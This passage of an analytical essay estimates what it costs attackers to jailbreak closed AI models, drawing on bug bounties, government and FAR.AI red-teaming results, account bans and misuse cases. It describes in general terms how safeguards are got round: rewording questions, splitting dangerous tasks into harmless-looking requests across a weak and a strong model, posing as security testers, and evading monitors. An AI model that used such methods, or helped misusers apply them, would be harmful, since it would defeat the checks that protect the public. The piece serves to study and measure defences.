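Secrecy keeps attackers from learning jailbreaks that work, but outsiders then have to rely on the company's account of how many were found and how serious they were.

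Public claims can be unreliable too. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information, according to Kovacs of SecurityWeek. It would be easy to mistake another model's outputs for Fable 5's, because the service passes blocked requests to a weaker model. In the private bounty, participants had to supply their message IDs. When a submission had answered at least two questions, Anthropic used the IDs to retrieve the exact exchange and grade it again.

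### Why a claimed prize doesn't describe an ordinary criminal

The people in these contests had more relevant experience than the typical person who might misuse a model. The private bounty's participants included university professors, academic researchers and contractors who test language models for a living. Most had jailbroken models before, and some hunted bugs full-time. If a few of these people succeed after dozens of hours, an ordinary criminal may never succeed without hiring one of them or copying their work.

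Passing the test may also be easier than getting useful help. Sharma and colleagues found that the best submissions mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless. Others got very long answers, which matched more of the checklist just because they contained more text. The researchers judged many of these answers much less useful than their scores implied. A $15,000 prize for answering questions at half detail therefore doesn't show that $15,000 would buy a working weapon design.

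But a prize also limits how hard people try. Participants could be paid once their answers had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to improve a method after that. Anthropic later added a 5% bonus for each answer that reached three-quarters of the detail. A state agency or a rich criminal group could keep working on a jailbreak for much longer than any bounty would justify.

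### Contest conditions and real ones

The table compares the contests with what an attacker would face when using an ordinary account.

| | In the contests | For a real attacker | Contest was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Organisers graded answers and told participants which ones passed | Has to judge or try out the answers | Easier |
| Failed attempts | Participants had permission to attack | Repeated blocks may lead to an investigation or a ban | Easier |
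| Changes to safeguards | The classifiers stayed the same throughout the demonstration | The provider can change them at any time | Easier |
| Cost of access | Anthropic supplied free use in its later bounties | Pays for accounts and use | Easier |
| Choice of method | One method had to answer every question for the top prize | Can use different jailbreaks for different questions | Harder |
| Strictness | The private bounty's classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | The provider has to keep refusals low enough for ordinary customers | Harder, in that bounty |

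Feedback probably matters most in biology and chemistry, where attackers can't quickly check an answer themselves. Participants in the demonstration learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Participants in later bounties also had sample questions with the marking criteria. Those in the private bounty learned which answers had passed and could usually resubmit once.

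The published rules don't mention account bans. In practice, participants could fail as often as they liked, because Anthropic had authorised them to attack the model. The company's post on the demonstration says that in ordinary use it could investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers.

Participants made about 114 attempts an hour against the newest design, so someone working for 30 hours at that rate would make about 3,400. If a provider closed each account after 50 attempts, an invented figure, the same search would use up about 68 accounts. An attacker could work more slowly or make fewer attempts that look suspicious, but either would make the search take longer.

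OpenAI's rule against triggering moderation only partly closes this gap. The winning prompt has to get through unnoticed, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the same requirement for the participant's earlier attempts. A real attacker has to avoid attention during the whole search for a working prompt.

The requirement for a single method makes the model look better protected than it is. Two of the four people or teams who answered all eight questions in the demonstration used separate jailbreaks, which made them ineligible for the larger prize but wouldn't matter to a criminal. The questions also varied in difficulty. In the private bounty, four submissions succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. An attacker who needed only the easier kind of help would face much weaker protection than the headline result suggests.

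### What this means for the search cost

Published results on questions about chemical and biological weapons suggest that S was about $3,000 to $10,000 in 2025 for a specialist who succeeded, valuing their time at $100 an hour. This assumes free access, feedback and no bans. Without those conditions, the same specialist would probably have to spend more, although they could save some effort by mixing methods. Someone with only average ability for these contests might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of time and still fail.

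By comparison, removing the safeguards from an open model of up to about 70 billion parameters probably costs hundreds of dollars at most. The classifiers therefore add most to the cost for people without a talent for jailbreaking. A specialist may pay only a few thousand dollars more to jailbreak the closed model the first time, but would have to pay that again whenever a fix stopped the jailbreak from working. A state agency or well-funded group could afford even the $370,000 implied by the whole demonstration, so the cost of finding a jailbreak is unlikely to stop it on its own.

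These estimates don't carry over to the newest models. Organisers have published no bounty results for Fable 5 or for any OpenAI model, and the hacking programme has no published prize on which to base even a rough estimate. None of the bounties covered fraud, where S is probably much lower.

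## What government and independent testers measured

Bounty results depend on who enters and how long they keep trying. Government testers are salaried specialists who attack one model after another, often before release and with the developer's help. FAR.AI has instead run one fixed set of attacks on several companies' models. The results seem to conflict, since the British government's testers have jailbroken every system they tested, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the leading closed models.

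### British tests up to 2025

The UK government's AI Security Institute began testing leading AI systems in November 2023. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The extracted answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so the jailbreaks barely reduced retained usefulness (q).

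Finding a jailbreak took longer on some newer systems. The institute tested two unnamed leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older one and over seven hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long. At $100 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for bounty hunters, the labour cost rose from about $17 to about $700.

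The second attack also required more skill. The expert broke the first system by finding and applying a weakness that was already public, which many people could have done. The second system required a new jailbreak, and the institute expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop one. For novices, the difficulty may therefore have risen much more than 40-fold.

Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, said the team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defences improved. The team was probably more skilled when it took seven hours than when it took 10 minutes, so the 40-fold figure may understate how much the safeguards improved. But the figure compares only two systems, and Davies called time a rough measure.

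He gave two more comparisons, which show how uneven the protection was.

| What the team compared | Slower to break | Faster to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| The same model, on different subjects | About 5 hours for biological misuse | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests |
| Recent models from different providers | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |

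The model in the second row was about 30 times harder to break on biology than on other subjects. Davies attributed the difference to the company's work on a narrow set of biological requests. The institute also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, even in subjects the safeguards were supposed to cover.

Testers jailbroke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed ones. However, the institute reports that open-weight models took about as long to jailbreak as closed models from less careful providers, or as well-defended closed models on less protected subjects. FAR.AI's written summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise. In the talk, Davies said only that defenders had made much less progress with open-weight models, so the number may come from a slide.

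This partly supports the sceptics. If a provider has put little work into safeguards, the effort S needed to find a way around them can be about as low for a closed model as for an open one, but the provider can still patch the weakness or close accounts.

More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. The institute and Gray Swan, a security company, ran a public contest to attack AI agents and compared each model's resistance with its score on the science test GPQA. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it can't. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into defences.

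It argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used models, even if they can be broken, can delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and easy to get, giving governments and others time to prepare.

### British tests of hacking safeguards in 2026

The institute's next published tests covered hacking. It released an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April 2026, according to Digital Today. The Decoder reports that the institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks the model carried out as an agent over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

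The institute and OpenAI repeated the exercise with GPT-5.6 over several rounds, with OpenAI changing the safeguards after the testers reported jailbreaks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round up to the card's publication in July, often within hours. Some allowed the model to complete long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and appeared not to lower its scores on public hacking tests. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute had found, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

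The institute's testers had far more information than an ordinary attacker. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, they knew the exact wording of its policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Knowing which layer blocked a request can save many tries, as in the earlier three-layer example. An attacker without this information would probably have needed much longer.

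In OpenAI's own tests, its hacking safeguards also appeared weaker than its biology safeguards. On sets of difficult examples, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk hacking cases, though the two sets may not have been equally hard.

### Tests by the US government

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic already had them. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments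 by then. This total doesn't show how often CAISI tried to defeat a model's safeguards, because CAISI also tests what models can do.

Anthropic gave US and British government researchers access to Claude and its classifiers at several stages of development. According to CyberScoop, the researchers found a new universal jailbreak and several prompt injections, which are attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. The universal jailbreak is relevant to deliberate misuse by a user. Prompt injection is often a different problem, because the user may be the victim. Finding the universal jailbreak showed that S was finite for those classifiers, but not how large it was.

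OpenAI has also worked with both governments to test its safeguards against biological misuse and the security of its products. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a study it conducted with Gray Swan, the UK institute and several AI companies, using data from a public contest in attacking AI agents. Such contests show how well models resist attacks from many people.

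### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues published FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, which compares four closed models: Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The team assembled attacks from 67 building blocks, most of which it had adapted from published papers, code and online forums. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

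The tests used 72 harmful requests for each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half of the requests asked for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and the other half were less technical but openly harmful.

Running all 1,500 attacks on every request would have cost too much, so the team narrowed them down in three rounds. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 new requests, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. The first round should have discarded few good attacks, because an attack that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing it.

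The team also sent each request ten times with no jailbreak at all, to see what someone could get just by asking repeatedly.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered at least once without a jailbreak, out of 360 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
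| Average spending per universal jailbreak, random attacks | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |

Expertise made a large difference against the weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the share rose from about 2% to 46%. Random and expert attacks did well in the same domains, which suggests that the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively. Against GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, the expert's attacks produced no universal jailbreaks either, and the result was the same for two older models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

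### How reliable the grading was

AI graders judged whether each answer complied with the request, addressed the attacker's aim and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist. To check the graders, members of FAR.AI's red team read 600 answers and reviewed their disagreements with the graders. The graders counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

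The graders miss so many successes that the 75% threshold is much stricter than it looks. If they miss 23.6% of successes, a jailbreak that works on every request scores about 76%, just above the threshold. In biology they missed a third of successes, so a perfect jailbreak would average 67% and usually fail the test. This could help explain why the team found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini.

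But the graders probably miss fewer of the answers that the best jailbreaks produce. They missed 27% of successes involving explosives, and the team still found universal jailbreaks in that domain for both models. The biology estimate is also uncertain because it comes from only 60 successful answers.

Grading errors probably don't explain why the strongest models did so well. The human reviewers read 200 answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and, after rechecking, found no successful jailbreaks. But the reviewers were not weapons experts, and neither they nor the AI graders tested whether the answers were correct.

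### How FAR.AI calculated the costs

The $58 for Grok is the team's total spending on random attacks against the model, divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. That implies a total of about $3,700. For Gemini, the total was about $5,000 for 18 jailbreaks. These averages don't show what an attacker would pay to find one jailbreak and check that it works.

Timm and colleagues' Appendix B estimates this cost separately for each domain. It assumes that the attacker tries candidate jailbreaks in random order and follows these steps:

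1. Test the candidate on eight harmful requests.
2. Discard it if it works on fewer than four.
3. Otherwise, continue until it has been tested on 103 requests, and stop searching if it works on at least 75% of them.

The attacker needs 103 requests to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. With that many, the attacker has about a 5% chance of mistaking the 75% jailbreak for a better one, and about an 80% chance of recognising the 85% one.

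In simplified notation, the estimated cost is

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × n × d

c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the share of candidates that pass the eight-request test, so the number in square brackets is the average number of requests used on each candidate. The attacker tries n candidates on average before one passes both tests. The last factor, d, corrects for successful jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. It equals 1 if they are all different and rises as they share more building blocks, because ten versions of one trick give the attacker fewer independent chances than ten different tricks.

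Suppose, with invented figures, that a request costs $0.10, a tenth of candidates pass the first test, which takes eight requests, and one in 50 passes both tests. The attacker uses 17.5 requests per candidate on average and tries 50 candidates, for a total of 875 requests. This costs $87.50 if d is 1 and $175 if d is 2. Without the first test, the attacker would use 103 requests on every candidate and pay $515 if d is 1.

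The table gives FAR.AI's estimates for the two weaker models. It also gives the share of harmful requests, sent without a jailbreak, that each service blocked before the model began to answer. Each share is an average across the two kinds of request.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, blocked | Grok 4.5, cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 |
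| Biological | 82% | Over $14,200 | 99% | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Hacking | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

For both models, biology was the only domain where the service blocked most requests before the model answered, and the only one with no universal jailbreaks. This suggests Google screened biology requests before they reached Gemini but did little such screening in the other domains. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked 90% of biology requests and 88% of hacking requests but only 1% of chemical ones. No attack was universal for chemical weapons either, so the model's own refusals or later checks must have stopped them. Fable 5's service blocked every request in all five domains.

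The cost depends heavily on the attacker's method. Without the eight-request test, the estimates rise to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini, excluding biology. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried.

The ranking of domains by cost is less consistent. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists hacking as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24 per jailbreak found. In the Appendix B estimates, hacking is the most expensive of the four domains where jailbreaks were found. Many of the successful hacking attacks may have shared components, which would lower the average cost per jailbreak but be much less help to an attacker who needs only one.

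The detailed results don't support the announcement's claim that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain. No attack was universal in biology for Grok 4.5, and the attacks found at random mostly passed the threshold in only one domain.

### What the $14,200 bound means

When no candidate works, the formula can't give a cost, because n would be infinite. Timm and colleagues instead use the statistical rule of three. If 3 in 1,000 candidates were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time. So after 1,000 failures, they can be 95% confident that the true share is at most about 3 in 1,000. An attacker would then need to try at least 333 candidates on average. Putting this limit into the cost calculation gives the bound of about $14,200.

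The bound applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend much less. If the average were $14,200, someone willing to spend $1,420 would have about a 10% chance of finding a jailbreak. The true average could also be far higher, or there might be no universal jailbreak among these combinations.

FAR.AI reports the same bound for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok and Gemini in biology. The formula would normally give different bounds for models with different prices, so FAR.AI seems to have applied one ceiling to all of them. The shared bound therefore can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is better protected than Gemini in biology.

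The bound also applies only to random combinations of FAR.AI's building blocks. A specialist who invents a new jailbreak in seven hours spends about $700 on labour, which doesn't contradict the bound because the specialist is using a different method.

### Why one team broke models that the other couldn't

The UK institute and FAR.AI both tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found universal hacking jailbreaks for both models, but none of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks was universal for either.

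The main reason is probably that FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance. Some included follow-up messages, but their wording didn't depend on the model's answers. The team left out methods that keep adjusting an attack until it succeeds because they cost too much to run on so many requests, though it acknowledges that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. One of these methods came from Davies and several co-authors. The institute's testers, by contrast, could study each failure and change their approach, with the help of information that OpenAI doesn't give ordinary users.

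Timing may also have mattered. The institute attacked GPT-5.6 while OpenAI was still improving its safeguards. FAR.AI tested the public version of Sol in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported.

OpenAI tested its later model, GPT-6 Astra, separately against fixed prompts and persistent attackers. In one test, attackers could change their strategy in response to the model's answers, and Astra passed only if it resisted every attempt within a set budget. This standard is much harder to meet than a high average refusal rate. A model that refused 91.5% of the time, the rate OpenAI reported for Astra's hacking tests, would resist ten independent attempts in a row only 41% of the time. OpenAI found that Astra did better than earlier models against the adaptive attackers too, again without the surrounding classifiers.

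Together, the British and FAR.AI results suggest how much an attacker's skill matters. The table uses $100 an hour for labour.

| Attacker | Weakly guarded closed model | Strongly guarded closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Novice who copies a public method | Minutes, if the method still works | Probably fails |
| Someone with FAR.AI's toolkit | About $100 to $600 per domain, except biology | No universal jailbreak found, and an average cost above $14,200 if one exists |
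| Government specialists | 10 to 30 minutes, or about $17 to $50 | About 5 to 7 hours, or $500 to $700 |

An attacker's skill matters much more against strongly guarded models than weakly guarded ones. Almost anyone who can find a public jailbreak may succeed against a weakly guarded model, but familiar jailbreaks mostly fail against a strongly guarded one, so an attacker has to invent a new jailbreak or get one from someone who has.

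The table has no row for a competent criminal who adapts attacks without inside information. Providers probably most need to test their safeguards against this kind of attacker, since novices usually fail against the best safeguards and government specialists usually succeed. The 2025 bounties came closest to such a test, but their conditions were mostly easier than a real attacker would face.

### What hours and dollars leave out

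The institute's hours cover only the time spent on a particular system, not the years its staff spent learning to jailbreak models and building tools. In the earlier formula for automated attacks, S = T/M + R, the seven hours are part of R, and the work of building the team and its tools is part of T.

Suppose, for illustration, that a team costs $2 million over two years and breaks 30 systems in that time. T/M is then about $67,000 per system, nearly a hundred times the $700 for the seven-hour attack. Hiring an experienced jailbreaker may spare a criminal most of that cost, which one starting from nothing would have to pay.

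FAR.AI's dollar figures cover the price of using the models but not the wages of the people who built the toolkit, prepared the requests or designed the expert attacks. FAR.AI says the figures measure difficulty for someone with its tools, not market prices. According to its announcement, a person could find some of the building blocks in about 15 minutes of searching online. Assembling them into an automated system and grading the results would take more work, although someone who finds a single public method that still works can skip that work.

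More computing power doesn't necessarily make up for less skill. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. With the best attack OpenAI found, the model completed 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a test of hacking ability, while the safeguards were active. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model completed none with that attack. The institute's specialists, who had extra information, often found universal jailbreaks within hours.

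The same search gives a rare measurement of q on long hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks when jailbroken and 83.6% otherwise, a q of about 0.99. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance, so almost all of the protection against that attack came from blocking. A task could involve hundreds of tool calls, and one blocked step might be enough to stop the model from finishing.

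Finding a universal jailbreak also doesn't show that someone could use the answers. The UK institute warns that its compliance measure doesn't assess whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could understand it. FAR.AI's graders didn't check for mistakes either.

Neither estimate includes what an attacker loses by getting caught, and the bounty results don't either. In the invented example above, the $87.50 covers only the model's fees for 875 harmful requests. At the earlier invented limit of 50 attempts per account, the attacker would also need 18 accounts before starting the actual project.

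## Monitoring, account bans and identity checks

Requests to a closed model normally leave a record on the provider's computers. After a jailbreak works, the provider can review that record, link it to other requests, close the account and inform the authorities. In the cost formula, bans lower N, and replacement accounts raise S and u. Someone running downloaded weights faces none of this, because the developer may never know what they are doing, as CBS News notes.

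### How an investigation works

A classifier that blocks requests has to decide within moments, while an investigator can take days to read an account's history and look for other accounts that belong to the same people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes such investigations in dozens of pages of cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic released the report on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

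An investigation often starts when software flags a request or an unusual pattern of use. Investigators then look for links such as shared servers or similar sign-up details. In one case, Anthropic connected 16 accounts to two Iranian units that were building surveillance tools. In another, it traced about 70 apparently independent news sites to one account through the system that hosted them all. Anthropic bans the accounts it finds, uses the findings to improve its detection and, where it thinks this appropriate, informs governments, victims and other AI companies.

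Reporting matters most to people who can't hide their identity. A student who asks about nerve agents under their own name and pays with their own bank card risks a visit from the police. Many of the people in Anthropic's cases used false identities, foreign phone numbers or servers that disguised their location. If banned, they lose an account but may face little risk of arrest, especially if they work for their own government.

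### The accounts an attacker uses up

An attacker's failed attempts can get their accounts banned while they are still searching for a jailbreak. If each account is banned after 50 flagged attempts, the invented limit used earlier, a search with 10,000 flagged attempts uses up 200 accounts. The table shows how the cost changes with other invented figures. The price of an account includes setup time.

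| Situation | Flagged attempts | Accounts used | Price per account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | 10,000 | 200 | $20 | $4,000 |
| Each ban also closes nine linked, unused accounts | 10,000 | 2,000 | $20 | $40,000 |
| The same, but the attacker buys accounts in bulk | 10,000 | 2,000 | $1 | $2,000 |
| Every account has to pass an identity check | 10,000 | 200 | $200 | $40,000 |
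| A specialist needs far fewer attempts | 500 | 10 | $20 | $200 |

Linking accounts makes the search ten times as expensive in this example, but cheap accounts more than cancel that increase. Bans also add little to the cost for a specialist who needs only 500 attempts. They add most for people who search by trial and error, including by automated search.

Some organisations can get thousands of accounts, so needing 200 would clearly not stop them. Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI companies of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It says Moonshot AI sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, or about 56 per account, and Xiaomi sent more than 400,000 through over 1,500 accounts, or about 270 per account. These companies weren't searching for weapons jailbreaks, and many of the accounts may have been able to send many more requests.

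### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

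The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also built software that split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and gave these to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, at times making several requests a second, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

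This sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the attackers. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so it's unclear how long detection took. By the time it detected them, the attackers had stolen passwords, copied databases and created a hidden account to get back into a victim's system. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

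The bans cut the attackers off from the model they relied on most, but couldn't recover the stolen data or lock the attackers out of the victims' networks. Evidence suggested that the group had passed its access to those networks to other teams after collecting the intelligence it wanted. Anthropic's warning probably helped those victims more than the bans did. The bans may have protected targets that the group hadn't yet broken into, unless it carried on with another model or by hand.

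Claude's errors also made the attackers' work harder. Its output often overstated its results, and sometimes included passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check everything. This lowered the retained usefulness q, although an unguarded version of the same model might have made the same mistakes.

### Biological research that could support weapons

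The September 2026 report includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The same research could help produce vaccines or drugs, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries. In all five cases, people got around Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries.

| Research | How it came to light | What Claude had already done | After the ban |
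|---|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | A classifier blocked a grant application in May 2026 | Helped build the platform that gave the scientists access | The operator returned within days and the research continued |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Anthropic discovered the user in May 2026, after weeks of use | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit text over thousands of messages | No return reported |
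| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Anthropic found a reseller's account with links to a banned group of accounts | Wrote a complete grant application in about an hour | No return reported, but the application already existed |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them | Anthropic banned the account in May 2026 for evading its location rules | Helped build both | No return reported |
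| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its location rules | Helped with designs and quarterly progress reports | No return reported |

The chikungunya case shows how a failed request can expose much more than one user. The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the grant application, but the subject and the link to a military institute worried Anthropic enough to investigate further. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, disguised their location and sent their requests through a service that stored no prompts or answers. The platform's developers used other accounts for their own work, and Anthropic could see what they did on those accounts.

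After its investigation, Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks and informed the authorities. The operator regained access within days and soon used new subscriptions under new identities. The scientists kept reaching Claude through business partners that stored no data. Claude later helped edit the results of the chikungunya research, so the first ban delayed this group very little.

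The bird flu researcher stayed on Anthropic's weaker models, Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, which had looser safeguards. The company describes the help as mainly clerical. If that is right, the classifiers on the stronger models limited the damage more than the ban did, since the ban came after weeks of work.

The venom and toxin cases are less reassuring about monitoring. Claude's biology classifier let nearly all of that work through, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic gave the users' location as the reason for both bans, so a scientist doing the same work from a permitted country might have kept their account.

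### What bans come too late to stop

In other cases too, the bans came after the users had obtained something that worked without Claude. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many requests, so the group hid the purpose of the software and spread the work over separate sessions. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that it could run offline.

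In Mali, someone, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. It was meant to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local computers with a local AI model, so closing the account stopped further help with the design but did not affect the system itself.

A ban prevents harm mainly when the provider detects the misuse before the user finishes the project. Some break-ins by the criminal group ShinyHunters took only hours. In one, an attacker went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban the next day would be too late for that company, though it might protect later targets. Biological work takes far longer because someone has to do the experiments, so detection after several weeks could still leave the authorities time to act. But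 the provider can't take back plans and advice the user has already saved.

Propaganda campaigns are easier to stop early, because people often use the model while they are still preparing. Anthropic says it removed a network of fake news sites before the sites had found a real audience. The network had published at least 8,913 articles by then. However, most of the propaganda Anthropic found attracted little genuine interest, so this campaign might have failed anyway.

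Fraud can reach many people before anyone stops it. In April 2026, Anthropic found a company in China that was using Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 fake profiles exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the company made money from it, so a monitor had to look at the operation as a whole to detect the fraud.

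Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes similar earlier cases, including a large extortion campaign, North Korean workers who got jobs under false pretences, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written.

### How often banned users return

Anthropic gives no overall figure for how often banned users return, and it could count only those it recognised. Individual cases show that organised groups can come back quickly. Besides the chikungunya platform, Anthropic describes operators connected with the Chinese company Alibaba who lost a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and soon moved their traffic to a second pool.

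An individual can keep several accounts going. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. Anthropic banned the accounts and said it expected the people responsible to try again. When a provider reports that a banned user has not returned, the user may have given up, moved to another model or come back unnoticed.

The number of returns also means little unless we know what each return required. A group that returns in two days with a new jailbreak and new accounts has spent S again, while one that reuses its old jailbreak has only needed new accounts. If the provider bans the accounts but doesn't fix the weakness that the jailbreak exploits, the jailbreak still works and N barely falls.

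### Splitting a task into harmless requests

An attacker who never asks for anything that looks harmful may not need a jailbreak and may not be flagged. Before a vehicle exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, the bomber asked ChatGPT about the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to show why testers shouldn't look only at openly dangerous requests.

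Researchers have tested an attack that uses two models. A weak open model, which never refuses, breaks a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. The attacker sends the parts to a strong closed model, which supplies most of the knowledge, and the weak model combines the answers.

The test needed questions that were too hard for weak models and that well-guarded models would refuse. The researchers had an AI model write about 4,800 candidates and kept only those that met both conditions and to which several strong models gave the same answer. That left 50 multiple-choice biology questions. The attacker could send the strong model up to twelve requests per question. The table gives the share answered correctly, with refusals counted as wrong.

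| Closed model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreak methods | Improved task splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |

Splitting a task into partial questions made the biggest difference with GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best. GPT-5 refused nearly all the complete questions but answered about half of the partial ones. Attackers therefore have more reason to split their tasks as refusals improve.

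The score of 51% overstates how much the attack would help in practice. If each question has four options, guessing gets a quarter of them right, so the attack probably found the answer to about a third of the questions. Splitting a question also makes the answer somewhat worse. Brown and colleagues found that asking the strong model directly worked better on questions it was willing to answer. In a real project, someone also has to know which parts to ask about, and a small open model may be poor at planning months of laboratory work.

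Real attackers split their work into smaller parts, with some success. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer who wanted surveillance malware. According to Anthropic, the safeguards did worse when the developer divided the work into smaller sessions. A Russian buyer of military goods had even less need to disguise requests, because asking for a price or a supplier's name is ordinary office work.

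### How well monitoring detects split tasks

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could catch these attackers. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

| Monitor | What it reads | AUC for jailbreaks | AUC for split tasks |
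|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, a small safety classifier | One request | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard, trained on these attacks | One request | 0.89 | 0.76 |
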